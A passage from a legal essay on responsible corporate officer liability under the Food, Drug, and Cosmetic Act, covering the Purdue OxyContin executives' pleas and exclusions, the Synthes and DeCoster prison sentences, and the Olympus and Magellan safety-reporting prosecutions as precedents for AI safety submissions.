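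The officers had good reasons to plead guilty. They avoided prison and the risk of a trial on more serious charges, and they did not have to admit to dishonesty. Even so, Goldenheim's lawyers argued in the *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim* that the conviction itself would punish him "harshly and permanently." They had a point, because most people who learn that an executive has a conviction for misbranding OxyContin will assume that he lied about it, and few will learn that under *Park* he could be convicted without having lied.

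Some lawyers thought the government had gone too far. Brownlee told the senators that a former U.S. attorney for Maine had written to Jones, calling the prosecution of the executives an unusual and perhaps unprecedented use of discretion. Defense lawyers had also suggested, in a paper for the American Bar Association, that Congress repeal the provision.

### Why the judge accepted no prison

The plea agreements specified the sentences. Jones could accept or reject the agreements, but the law barred him from negotiating them. If he rejected any of them, the government would drop the charges and decide later whether to prosecute again. He therefore had to weigh an imperfect deal against the possibility that there would be no further prosecution.

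More than twenty people who considered themselves victims spoke at the hearing in Abingdon, Virginia, including parents of young adults who had died of overdoses. The news report *3 Executives Spared Prison in OxyContin Case* (2007) described Jones as seeming troubled that he could not send the executives to prison.

Insurers and at least one patient wanted the court to order restitution beyond what the agreements provided. Purdue replied that an insurer would have to prove that a particular sales representative had misled a particular doctor into prescribing OxyContin instead of a cheaper painkiller. Jones agreed that sorting out causation would take months or years, and he left the private claims to civil settlements and lawsuits. He would have liked the agreements to direct some of the money to drug education and treatment, but he did not think this omission justified rejecting them.

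He considered whether to send the officers to prison. They had no criminal records and had done charitable work, and the government believed that convictions based on strict liability would deter the industry by themselves. But the potential damage was substantial, and the officers had voluntarily taken responsibility for the business and been "generously rewarded" for it. He called the question "a close one" and decided against prison because the government had not proved that the officers knew of the wrongdoing.

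That reason depended partly on the plea bargain. The prosecutors had agreed to charge an offense that did not require knowledge, so nobody presented the evidence on knowledge at a trial. Jones then declined to imprison the officers because nobody had proved knowledge. *Federal judge in Virginia accepts plea deal, big fines for OxyContin makers* (2007), an Institute for Rural Journalism post, quotes The Roanoke Times as reporting that he said in court it would be improper to jail people for something they did not actually do. If every judge took that view, nobody convicted solely as a responsible officer would go to prison, even though Congress provided for up to a year.

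### The prosecutors' 2006 memorandum

In *Origins of an Epidemic*, a report for The New York Times, Barry Meier (2018) revealed that Brownlee's prosecutors had written a confidential 120-page memorandum in 2006 recommending felony charges against all three officers, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. In *2006 Dept of Justice memo that recommended CRIMINAL charges against PURDUE PHARMA*, Gerald Posner (2020) drew attention to a separate six-page memorandum, dated October 6, 2006, that also recommended felony charges.

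Purdue's executives had testified, in Congress and elsewhere, that they did not learn of growing OxyContin abuse until early 2000. The prosecutors thought this was false and collected evidence of earlier warnings. From 1997 through 1999, sales representatives had used "street value," "crush" or "snort" in 117 internal notes of visits to doctors and other medical professionals. Udell wrote to a colleague in early 1999 that the company had found internet references to abuse of its opioids. Goldenheim had received a medical article on how easily people could extract morphine from MS Contin, an older Purdue drug. In June 2000 the head of marketing emailed Friedman that he used to hear of MS Contin abuse all the time. Friedman forwarded the email to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?"

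Prosecutors understandably found that question suspicious. But most of the evidence in Meier's report concerns whether the officers knew that people were abusing Purdue's drugs, while the company's crime was making false claims about OxyContin. An executive could have known about some abuse without knowing that sales representatives were telling doctors that the drug gave no buzz. Still, an executive who knew that abusers sought out the drug and that his company promoted it as less attractive to them would have had good reason to think the promotion was misleading.

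The officers have always said that they did nothing wrong and that they acted quickly once they learned of the problem in 2000. In September 2006 their lawyers spent two days trying to persuade the prosecutors that the case would fail in court, and offered evidence that the men had not known of significant abuse before 2000. Andrew Good, who represented Goldenheim, later said that nobody had brought charges of false testimony or concealment "because none of that happened." He also pointed out that the defense had to respond without seeing the memorandum.

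At least some of the evidence has innocent explanations. MS Contin was a different product, and a company that sells opioids will always hear of some thefts and arrests. When a doctor was arrested in Florida in 1999, Friedman wrote that he did not want the company to overreact, because this was not a repetitive pattern. He may have been hiding a problem, or he may not yet have seen one. Prosecutors wrote the memorandum to get permission to indict, and no jury heard the other side's answer to it.

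The local prosecutors could not make the decision themselves. Senior Justice Department officials in Washington met the defense lawyers and did not support the indictments, according to four lawyers who took part in the discussions or heard about them at the time. Alice Fisher, then head of the department's criminal division, did not answer Meier's questions about the reasons. Joseph Rannazzisi, a former Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) official, recalled Brownlee telling him that he was "outgunned" by a company with unlimited resources. Brownlee had testified in 2007 that he considered the misdemeanor charges appropriate. Both accounts may be true, since a prosecutor who can't get approval for a felony case may still think a misdemeanor is better than nothing.

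Jones had rejected the suggestion that politics earned Purdue a favorable deal, because he knew Brownlee and was sure that neither Brownlee nor his career prosecutors would tolerate interference. But officials in Washington had turned down the charges those prosecutors preferred, so Jones's confidence in the local prosecutors was less relevant than he seems to have thought. The memorandum does not show that he was wrong about interference, since the officials may have turned down the charges only because they expected to lose.

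The strict-liability misdemeanor was therefore probably a compromise. The prosecutors believed that the officers had acted deliberately, the officers denied it, and the Justice Department did not want a trial. Because the crime does not require knowledge, they could all agree on a conviction without agreeing on what had happened.

Responsible corporate officer liability is usually justified on a different ground, that it makes executives supervise their companies carefully. The three Purdue officers received probation and paid $34.5 million. Their convictions would have been the same whether they had knowingly let a fraud continue, as the prosecutors believed, or had failed to notice it, as the officers maintained. The public therefore learned very little about the officers from the convictions, and would have learned more from a trial. According to Stanford's Scope blog, Meier argued in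 a talk that the evidence would have been an "awakening" for doctors and legislators even if the jury had acquitted the executives.

### Exclusion: from 20 years to 12

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can exclude people from federal health care programs such as Medicare. The programs will not pay for anything that an excluded person furnishes, orders or prescribes, so a company that depends on them has little reason to employ an excluded executive. Some convictions make exclusion mandatory. For others, exclusion is at the department's discretion. These include misdemeanors "relating to fraud" in connection with health care and misdemeanors relating to the unlawful distribution of a controlled substance. In these discretionary cases, exclusion lasts three years unless aggravating circumstances justify a longer period or mitigating circumstances justify a shorter one.

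In March 2008 the department's inspector general notified the officers that he was excluding each of them for 20 years, on both grounds. He cited as aggravating factors that the offense had lasted more than a year, caused financial loss, and harmed patients. He later cut the period to 15 years because the officers had helped the authorities combat OxyContin abuse. An administrative law judge upheld the 15 years in January 2009. She called the costs to government programs and individuals "astronomical," according to the inspector general's office (HHS-OIG, 2009).

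The officers appealed within the department. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Final Decision on Review of Administrative Law Judge Decisions* (2009) upheld the exclusions but reduced them to 12 years, because the record did not contain substantial evidence of harm to patients or others. The regulation concerns harm from the acts behind the conviction. CBS News' *OxyContin Maker, Execs Fined $634.5M* reported that the DEA had by 2002 blamed OxyContin for 146 deaths and for contributing to 318 more, but it is hard to trace a particular death to a false sales pitch. Purdue had used the same difficulty to resist restitution.

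Purdue Frederick itself agreed to a 25-year exclusion as part of the settlement. The exclusion did not cover an affiliate, Purdue Pharma, which continued to sell OxyContin under a five-year monitoring agreement with HHS, while the officers could not continue their careers through an affiliate.

### *Friedman v. Sebelius*

The officers sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Friedman v. Sebelius*, 2010). They appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which decided the case in July 2012.

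The officers argued that their misdemeanor did not relate to fraud, and so could not trigger an exclusion, because fraud requires knowledge and the misdemeanor did not. The government replied that the exclusion depended on the facts behind the conviction. The officers had pleaded guilty to failing to prevent a fraud, and without the fraud there would have been no crime.

Ginsburg, writing for the court, agreed with the government. He relied first on the ordinary meaning of "relating to," which is very broad. The statute's list also includes theft, embezzlement and "other financial misconduct." No crime is called financial misconduct, so he reasoned that Congress must have meant what people had done. Neighboring provisions also used "relating to" for factual connections. He concluded that the department could exclude someone for a misdemeanor that required no proof of knowledge, if the conduct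 behind it had a factual connection to fraud.

The officers thought this result was absurd. Under a related statute, people who negligently submit false claims do not face exclusion, but officers who may not have been negligent would. Ginsburg answered that the related statute also imposes a mandatory fine, and he did not find it illogical to require less culpability, or none, for a lighter penalty.

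The officers also objected on constitutional grounds. They argued that exclusion could end a career, whereas Justice Jackson in *Morissette* had tolerated strict liability partly because the penalties were commonly small. Ginsburg replied that exclusion is not a criminal penalty, and that the Constitution surely lets the government stop doing business with senior officers who had the power to prevent a fraud against it but failed to do so.

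He may be right as a matter of constitutional law. The government has an interest in choosing whom it pays, whether or not the person deserves punishment. But his answer does little to address Jackson's reasoning about fairness. An officer deciding whether to plead guilty presumably cares about what will happen to him, and the exclusion may well have harmed these men more than probation and a $5,000 fine did. When Jones found their punishment adequate, he did not mention that the officers might be excluded. After the ruling, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised on Mondaq, a website that publishes legal commentary, that anyone pleading guilty to this misdemeanor should first try to get a government assurance against exclusion.

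Judge Williams disagreed with his colleagues about the meaning of the statute. He wrote that "relating to", taken literally, has almost no limit, and that the department's test of a "common sense connection" amounted to refusing to interpret the phrase. He thought that, in context, the statute required something close to the moral guilt of fraud. He gave the example of someone convicted of filing false environmental reports, and said the department's test offered no way to decide whether that was financial misconduct. Ginsburg declined to settle such cases in advance, because the officers had not raised the point and their own convictions plainly related to a fraud. A legislature that wanted to ban people from an industry for false safety reports could avoid the problem by listing the offenses that trigger the ban.

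Williams also wrote in a footnote that the government "does not remotely suggest" that it could prove the officers' guilty knowledge. He was describing the government's position in 2012. Federal prosecutors had proposed to prove that knowledge in the 2006 memorandum, which was still confidential when he wrote.

The officers did win on the length of the exclusion. The appeals board had defended the 12 years by citing earlier exclusions of ten years or more, but those were all mandatory exclusions with a five-year minimum, and each involved either a felony or Medicare fraud for which the person had gone to prison. The longest period the board had ever approved under the provision used against the officers was four years. Ginsburg held that the board had departed from its own precedents without explaining why, but he did not hold that 12 years was too long. Chief Judge Sentelle dissented on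 this point and would have left the 12 years in place, because he thought the statute allowed judges to check only the evidence and the law.

The court sent the case back so that the department could explain the 12 years or choose another period. Ropes & Gray predicted that the department would struggle to justify such a long exclusion. If the exclusions ran from the notices of March 2008, the officers had already been excluded for more than four years when they won, which was longer than any period the board had previously approved under that provision. It is unclear what period the department finally chose for the officers, one of whom, Udell, died in 2013.

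### The second guilty plea

In 2020 Purdue Pharma agreed to plead guilty to federal crimes, but the government charged no executive or owner. According to the Associated Press' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026), the company admitted falsely telling the DEA that it had an effective program to keep its painkillers off the black market. It also admitted paying doctors through a speakers program to prescribe its drugs, and paying a medical records company to send doctors patient information that encouraged opioid prescriptions.

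Federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo of New Jersey sentenced Purdue Pharma on April 28, 2026. Hagstrom's *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026) reports that she ordered the company to pay $5.5 billion. Reuters' *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement* (2026) explains that the Justice Department had agreed to collect only $225 million so that the rest of Purdue's assets could go to its creditors, mostly state and local governments. The sentencing cleared the way for a $7.4 billion settlement. Purdue planned to leave bankruptcy on May 1 as a new nonprofit company making treatments for addiction and overdose.

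Arleo listened to victims for about five hours. She said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, and told the victims she knew that "those who started the epidemic" would serve no time.

The second plea is evidence that the first did not stop the company from breaking the law, despite a $600 million payment, the conviction of three senior executives and five years of monitoring. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the officers' convictions. Goldenheim had left in 2004 and Friedman in 2007, so we can learn little from the second case about whether a conviction changes the behavior of the person convicted. The offenses also differed, since Purdue admitted in 2007 to making false claims about addiction and in 2020 to paying doctors and deceiving a regulator. The first case may have made managers more careful about what they told doctors, and the company might have behaved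 worse without it, but we can't tell from one company.

The government also did not use the doctrine against Purdue's officers a second time. Purdue gave a regulator, the DEA, false assurances about the company's own safeguards, but prosecutors did not charge any officer over them, even with a misdemeanor.

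## Prison sentences: the Synthes and DeCoster cases

The FDCA has always allowed up to a year in prison for the misdemeanor, and judges occasionally imposed prison time. In *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943), a federal appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for a company president over adulterated eggs. But Dotterweich, Park and the Purdue officers all stayed out of prison, and other executives could reasonably have expected to do so too. That expectation became much less reasonable in late 2011, when a judge in Philadelphia sent four medical device executives to prison. In 2015 a judge in Iowa sentenced two egg producers, a father and son, to three months each. The egg producers asked higher courts to rule that the Constitution forbids prison for this crime.

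### Bone cement

Synthes made devices for repairing broken bones, and its subsidiary Norian made cements for treating fractures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), the companies ran clinical trials of the cements without the FDA's authorization, in spinal surgery for vertebral fractures, which are painful and common among elderly people. The label on one of the cements, Norian XR, warned against this use.

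Before the marketing began, pilot studies had shown that the cement caused clots when it mixed with human blood in a test tube. Such clots had lodged in the lungs of a pig. The company promoted the cement for spinal fractures anyway, and stopped only after a third patient died on the operating table, in January 2004. It did not recall Norian XR. A recall would have required it to give the FDA details of the three deaths. That May and June, it made false statements to the FDA during an inspection.

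Norian pleaded guilty to a felony conspiracy and 110 misdemeanors. The four executives had each pleaded guilty in mid-2009 to a single misdemeanor count of shipping adulterated and misbranded cement, according to the trade publication Orthopedics This Week. Fierce Biotech's *Ex-Synthes exec sentenced to 9 months in prison* reported that the Justice Department wanted a full year for them. They had hoped for probation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements* (2011). Judge Legrome Davis sentenced three of them in November 2011. The Associated Press' *Prison for exec in fatal bone cement case* reported that he sentenced the fourth, Richard Bohner, in December.

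| Executive | Position | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Huggins | President, Synthes North America | 9 months |
| Thomas Higgins | President, Synthes Spine | 9 months |
| Richard Bohner | Vice president of operations | 8 months |
| John Walsh | Director of regulatory and clinical affairs | 5 months |

Davis also fined each man $100,000. The prison sentences were long for a misdemeanor. Rebensdorf recounts that in 1988 a judge gave a year and a day to two executives of the baby food company Beech-Nut, whom a jury had convicted of felonies for knowingly selling sugar-based concentrate as apple juice. Both executives appealed. Huggins and Higgins received three quarters of the Beech-Nut sentence for a crime that required no knowledge.

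Davis justified the prison terms by what he thought the men had known and done. At Huggins's hearing he rated the wrongfulness of the conduct "11 on a scale of 10," according to WHYY's *Execs head to jail for flouting corporate responsibility*. Higgins later objected that he had not known his conduct was illegal and that nobody could go to prison for a strict liability offense. Davis replied in writing that Higgins had "personally participated in an elaborate, carefully implemented scheme," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge reaffirms 9-month sentence of Synthes executive* (2011). He found that Higgins knew the cement was potentially dangerous and "knew or should have known" that it needed more testing before surgeons could use it safely. The second finding is weaker because it could also apply to someone who was only careless.

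Knowledge therefore mattered greatly, but only at sentencing. A judge choosing a sentence may consider facts beyond those in the guilty plea if he finds them more likely than not to be true. This gives prosecutors a large advantage, because they can convict an executive without proving knowledge to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, then present evidence of it to a judge under a lower standard. The Purdue officers had avoided this risk because their plea agreements specified the sentences. Davis told Higgins that pleading guilty to a strict liability offense did not entitle him to probation.

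Bohner's lawyer told Davis that the company's board chairman, whom prosecutors had not charged, was the ultimate authority and responsible for the trials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Three former Synthes officials sentenced to prison* (2011). Even if this was true, it would not have been a defense under *Park*, because several people can each have the authority to stop the same violation. Bohner, for example, was Walsh's supervisor, and both went to prison.

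### The Iowa egg farms

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg through a trust. The Iowa company had five million laying hens in 73 barns, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In August 2010 federal and state officials traced a nationwide salmonella outbreak to the company, which recalled hundreds of millions of eggs.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) linked 1,939 reported illnesses to the outbreak. Assuming 29 unreported cases for every confirmed one, it estimated that more than 56,000 people may have fallen ill. Judges and journalists usually cite this estimate rather than the reported count. Judge Mark Bennett of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa described one of the worst cases in *United States v. Quality Egg, LLC* (2015). A boy spent eight days in intensive care, and the antibiotics that saved his life left him needing stainless steel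 caps on his teeth.

FDA inspectors found live and dead mice and frogs in the laying areas. One room held so much manure that the pile had pushed a screen out of the door, which let rodents in. Elsewhere, uncaged chickens climbed manure eight feet high to reach the laying hens. The FDA calculated from Quality Egg's tests that 1 egg in 516 carried salmonella, compared with an expected 1 in 20,000. At that rate, the company's output of more than a million eggs a day would have included nearly 2,000 contaminated eggs.

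The company had also lied about its precautions for years. Before annual audits for a major customer, US Foodservice, employees filled in missing sanitation and pest control reports on pre-signed blank forms. The company told the auditors that it tested its flocks for salmonella, but it never did. It told the customer that it would divert eggs from the market if its salmonella tests came back positive, but it did not. Employees put false dates on old eggs. They twice bribed a federal inspector to release eggs he had held back for poor quality, the first time with $300 from petty cash.

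Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies, for the bribery and the false dates, and to a misdemeanor for the contaminated eggs. The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers. The prosecutors let Bennett decide whether prison was warranted. In April 2015 he sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

### What the DeCosters knew

Critics often say the doctrine punishes innocent people. A paper for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, argues that a company president can almost always be convicted, however reasonably he behaved, because he could have fired the wrongdoer in time. The DeCosters' lawyers similarly said that their clients had "no knowledge of the conduct underlying the offense."

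The prosecutors accepted part of this, stipulating that they had found nobody at Quality Egg who knew, between January and August 12, 2010, that the eggs it was selling were contaminated. Until July 2010, no law required the company to test its eggs. The DeCosters had hired experts, cleaned the barns and given the hens a second vaccine. They had tested some eggs once, in April 2009, after hearing of an outbreak at a Minnesota restaurant that bought from them, and found no salmonella.

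But someone who doesn't know that eggs are contaminated can still know that they may well be. Quality Egg tested its hens and barns from time to time, and some tests came back positive for salmonella in 2006. Positive results became more frequent until the fall of 2010, and the DeCosters were "generally aware" of them as they came in. Salmonella in a barn does not prove that the eggs carry it, but it is a good reason to check. The single clean sample from 2009 was weak reassurance, because at the contamination rate the FDA later calculated, a hundred eggs chosen at random would all be clean about four times in five.

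The DeCosters also knew how to fix the problem, because they had eliminated salmonella from their Maine farms by following the advice of a poultry disease specialist and a rodent expert. In 2009 they hired the same two men for their Iowa farms, but they later conceded that they had not effectively used the Maine methods in Iowa.

The evidence about the bribes is less clear. One witness would have testified that he told Peter about the first bribe afterward, and that Peter told him never to do it again. Another would have said that Jack, some time after hearing that an employee had "taken care of" some retained eggs, remarked, "Way to get those eggs out the door." The prosecutors thought the evidence conflicted, and did not ask Bennett to find that either man knew of the bribes at any particular time. They had no evidence that either knew about the false dates. The appeals court later wrote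 that Bennett had found that the DeCosters knew about the bribery, a firmer claim than the prosecutors were willing to make.

Bennett concluded that the DeCosters "knew, or should have known," of the risk and of the measures that would have reduced it. He treated them as similar to Higgins and unlike "a mere unaware corporate executive." The comparison is a little unfair to the DeCosters, because Higgins had helped decide to go ahead with illegal trials. Nobody proved that the DeCosters knew the eggs were contaminated, but it is hard to see them as careful men whose employees let them down.

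Neither case shows a careful executive going to prison. But if *Park* requires no negligence, a careful executive could be convicted of the same charge. The DeCosters did not admit carelessness when they pleaded guilty, and the judge's findings that made them look blameworthy came later.

### The constitutional argument against prison

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty without due process of law. The DeCosters conceded that Congress could hold them criminally liable without proof of a guilty mind, but they argued that a judge could then impose only a fine or probation, not prison.

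Strict liability alone would not have supported the DeCosters' argument against prison, because courts have upheld long sentences for defendants who did not know a crucial fact. In 2007 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, upheld a 110-month prison sentence for sexual abuse of a minor, although prosecutors had not had to prove that the defendant knew the victim was underage. But that defendant had committed the act himself, whereas the DeCosters argued that their crime was vicarious as well as strict, because it rested on violations by other people who had not acted with criminal intent either. They reasoned that nothing about an officer could justify imprisoning him if he neither committed the act nor had a guilty mind.

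They had some support in earlier rulings. The highest courts of Pennsylvania, Georgia and Minnesota had ruled that due process forbids imprisoning someone for another person's violation of the liquor laws. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Atlanta wrote that prison requires some personal blameworthiness beyond a "responsible relation" to the offense, a phrase that resembles the standard in *Dotterweich*.

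Bennett was not persuaded, because the Pennsylvania and Minnesota courts had interpreted their own state constitutions and the Georgia court had taken the extreme position of forbidding even fines. The DeCosters also cited Cardozo's 1918 labor opinion, but Cardozo had left open the question of prison. Bennett pointed out that another judge in that case, Frederick Crane, had wanted to answer it. Crane thought the law could not imprison an employer for an act "which he in no way can prevent." That limit resembles the impossibility defense in *Park*, and it would not have helped the DeCosters, who never claimed they were powerless.

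In their second argument, based on due process, the DeCosters drew on Justice Jackson's remarks in *Morissette* about small penalties and little harm to reputation, and said that prison is not a small penalty.

They also invoked the Eighth Amendment, which bars prison terms that are grossly disproportionate to the crime. This argument was much weaker, because judges almost never strike down a sentence on that ground. Bennett thought even the one-year maximum would have been constitutional, given the harm to consumers, the two men's control over the company and Jack's criminal record. In 2003, Bennett had sentenced Jack to probation for knowingly continuing to employ unauthorized workers.

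### Three judges, three answers

The DeCosters lost by two votes to one in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), but the judges disagreed about why.

Judge Diana Murphy (not the Justice Murphy who dissented in *Dotterweich*) wrote the lead opinion and denied that the liability was vicarious. She reasoned that under *Park* an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent or correct a violation. Jack had decided which barns to test, Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents, and they had not done enough about conditions they knew about. She concluded that they were "liable for negligently failing to prevent the salmonella outbreak." She did not say clearly whether prosecutors must always prove negligence or whether the DeCosters happened to be negligent.

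She then answered the argument about small penalties by saying that three months was relatively short, and that the court had held in an earlier case that even a year counts as "relatively small." As for reputation, the DeCosters would not be felons, and the record did not show that they would face further civil sanctions. This answer is the least convincing part of her opinion. Few people who have served three months in prison would call it a small penalty, and in the Purdue case the government had counted on the stigma of a misdemeanor conviction to deter other executives. Her reasoning would also be hard to extend to the FDCA's three-year felony for repeat offenders, and she herself cited, for contrast, another appeals court's decision that a felony with a two-year maximum was not a small penalty.

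Judge Gruender agreed with the result but not all of this reasoning. He thought prison for truly vicarious liability "would raise serious due process concerns." He avoided the problem by reading *Park* to require negligence before an officer can be convicted for a subordinate's violation.

He gave three reasons. First, he agreed with Justice Stewart's reading of *Park*, and noted that the majority had not objected to it. Second, if a statute has two plausible meanings and one would raise serious constitutional problems, judges should choose the other. Third, the Supreme Court tends to interpret statutes so that they do not criminalize a broad range of innocent conduct. Without a negligence requirement, an officer would be a criminal for failing to prevent every possible violation.

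Gruender's rule would apply only to supervisors. Someone who personally ships bad food would still face strict liability, and Gruender saw no constitutional obstacle to imprisoning such a person. The rule is attractive because it would protect an executive who had run a sound inspection program. But it has the same problem as Stewart's reading, since nobody had asked Park's jurors about negligence.

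Gruender's view also raises a problem in the DeCosters' own case. If negligence is an element of the crime, prosecutors must ordinarily prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, or the defendant must admit it. Bennett had found negligence himself, under the lower standard of proof. The DeCosters had objected that a judge could not find the facts that made prison lawful, and Bennett called one version of this argument "silly" because the maximum sentence was a year whatever he found. The objection looks much stronger on Gruender's view, since the finding of negligence made prison permissible. But the DeCosters had agreed in their pleas to let the judge find the facts, and Gruender noted that they had dropped the objection on appeal. A future defendant who went to trial could insist that the jury decide whether there was negligence.

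Judge Beam, dissenting, would have ruled out prison. He relied on more recent Supreme Court decisions, chiefly *Staples v. United States* (1994), where the Court threw out a conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun because prosecutors had not proved that the owner knew the gun could fire automatically. Beam thought judges should presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless Congress expressly says otherwise, and that Congress had no power to authorize prison without one. He called *Greenbaum* "clearly wrong" and considered Higgins's case different because Higgins had taken part personally.

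Murphy answered that under *Staples* itself, judges should look at what a statute regulates, and that food that can poison people belongs among the exceptions. Beam's account of the facts is also open to objection. He wrote that the government had conceded that nobody at Quality Egg knew of "any salmonella contamination." But the stipulation concerned contamination of the eggs the company sold, and the DeCosters had been receiving positive tests from their barns for years. Beam treated their ignorance about the eggs as evidence against negligence, but a negligent person is often ignorant because he did not check.

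### What the decision settled

Murphy and Gruender agreed that a judge may imprison an officer who negligently failed to prevent a violation. That holding binds federal trial judges in the Eighth Circuit's seven states. No other judge joined Murphy's argument that a short sentence is acceptable without a guilty mind, because Gruender joined her due process discussion only as far as it relied on negligence. Two of the three judges, Gruender and Beam, thought that imprisoning an officer purely for what subordinates did would be unconstitutional or at least constitutionally doubtful.

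The decision therefore leaves open whether an officer who took reasonable care can be imprisoned, or even convicted, under *Park*. A prosecutor who wants a prison sentence in those states would be wise to prove negligence.

Business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the main drug industry association, had supported the DeCosters on appeal. In September 2016 the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case with all its judges, although three judges would have granted the rehearing. On May 22, 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court (2017) refused to hear the case. *Egg Executives Get Prison Time* (Henderson, 2017) reports that the Court gave no reasons. Such a refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the lower court's decision. By late June, Jack DeCoster, then 83, and his son, 53, were headed to prison.

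## Missing and false safety reports: the Olympus and Magellan cases

The companies in the cases so far had sold contaminated food, promoted a drug dishonestly or put a device to an unauthorized use. A company can also break the FDCA by giving the FDA false information or failing to report to it. In December 2018 a former executive of Olympus, a Japanese maker of medical scopes, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor after the company failed to file a report about infected patients. In March 2025 three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, which made blood tests for lead, pleaded guilty to felonies after the company hid a malfunction. These are the closest precedents for prosecuting an executive over an inaccurate AI safety submission.

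### Device reports and drug reports

According to FDA Law Blog's *Failure to File Adverse Event Reports Results in Criminal Pleas* (2018), a device manufacturer must report to the FDA when it becomes aware of information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again.

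Section 331 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited acts*, makes it an offense to fail to file these reports (paragraph (e)) or to fail to furnish required information about devices (paragraph (q)(1)). Paragraph (q)(2) bans materially false device reports. None of the three provisions mentions knowledge.

Under the *Park* test, prosecutors could therefore convict an officer over a false device report even if neither the officer nor the employee who wrote it knew it was false. But if a report is missing, somebody at the company must have known something, though not necessarily the officer, because the duty to report a problem arises only when the manufacturer becomes aware of it.

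In practice, prosecutors have used a less direct charge, shipping misbranded devices. Under section 352(t)(2), part of the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a device is misbranded if its manufacturer fails to file these reports, and shipping it across state lines violates section 331(a). This charge probably also helps prosecutors obtain a fine of twice the company's gain, since the gain from selling misbranded devices is much easier to measure than the gain from not filing a report.

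The law on drug reports is narrower. Paragraph (e) lists the reports that makers of approved drugs must file about experience with those drugs, so failing to file one is a misdemeanor even without knowledge. But paragraph (q)(2), on false reports, names only devices and tobacco products. Apart from special provisions such as the one on clinical trial information, a drug company does not seem to commit the misdemeanor by filing a false report in good faith. Prosecutors would usually need 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general felony of making false statements to the government, which requires knowledge. It is hard to see a principled reason for the difference, since a false report can conceal a dangerous drug as easily as a dangerous device.

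### Olympus's duodenoscopes

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat into the small intestine. Hospitals clean and reuse it, so bacteria that survive cleaning can infect the next patient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes* describes three groups of infections connected to one Olympus model, the TJF-Q180V.

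| Hospital | Date | Infected patients | What Olympus did not file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus Medical Center, Netherlands | Early 2012 | About 22 | Supplemental report |
| Kremlin Bicetre, France | July 2012 | 5 | Initial report |
| Clinique de Bercy, France | November 2012 | 3 | Supplemental report |

A manufacturer that learns something new after its first report must file a supplemental one. Olympus had already told the FDA about two of the three groups, and its offense in those cases was failing to report what it learned later. In the summer of 2012, it obtained a report from an independent expert at Delft University of Technology, who had found cracks, corners and crevices in the scope's tip that could harbor bacteria and were very difficult to clean. The expert recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes.

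Between August 2012 and October 2014, Olympus shipped hundreds of the scopes in the United States, for about $40 million in revenue and $33 million in gross profit. It pleaded guilty to three misdemeanor counts of distributing misbranded devices. Judge Stanley Chesler fined it $80 million and ordered it to forfeit another $5 million. The ordinary maximum of $200,000 a count would have capped the fine at $600,000.

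Hisao Yabe, formerly Olympus's top regulatory official, pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor count. His responsibilities had included reporting adverse events in the United States. He admitted that he knew of the duty to file supplemental reports and was involved in the failure to file one about the Erasmus infections and the Delft expert's findings. He faced up to a year in prison. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Adverse-Event Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec* gives his sentence as one year's probation and a $5,000 fine.

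To convict Yabe, prosecutors would have needed to show only that the report was missing and that he had the authority to file it. But his admissions about what he knew make the conviction much easier to defend. Unlike Park, who had delegated sanitation to people in another city, Yabe was responsible for the reporting himself and knew the rule. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no charge against anyone above him, although a more senior executive might also have had the authority to make sure Olympus filed the report.

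### Magellan's lead tests

Magellan's best-selling device, LeadCare II, was small enough for a doctor's office, and the company estimated in 2017 that the device accounted for more than half of all lead tests in the United States. LeadCare Ultra was for hospitals and laboratories. With both, the user mixed blood with a solution that separates lead from the red blood cells, then tested the mixture. When the blood came from a vein, the result was often too low if the user tested the mixture right away, and higher if the mixture had stood for some hours. The Ultra's label allowed users to test right away.

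A falsely low reading could harm a child. No level of lead in the blood is safe, and at the time the CDC recommended that doctors look for the source of exposure once a child's level reached 5 micrograms per deciliter. If the device wrongly showed a level just below that threshold, doctors might not look for a source such as lead paint in the child's home.

Magellan's mistake may have been honest at first. The accuracy figures on the Ultra's label came from a study at two hospital laboratories. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Magellan Diagnostics, Inc* (2024), which contains the company's plea agreement and the charges, the study did not control how long the mixture stood. If the laboratories usually waited before testing, they were unlikely to notice the fault.

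Magellan found the fault because the FDA, before clearing the Ultra for sale, asked how it performed at different temperatures and humidities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Magellan Diagnostics, Inc*, which sets out separate felony charges against the company, dates the tests to June 27, 2013. The employee who ran them sent the results that day to Reba Daoust, the director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs. Daoust emailed colleagues with the subject line "HELP" and wrote that the results were "consistently low." By the next day she had told Amy Winslow, the chief executive, and Hossein Maleknia, the chief operating officer.

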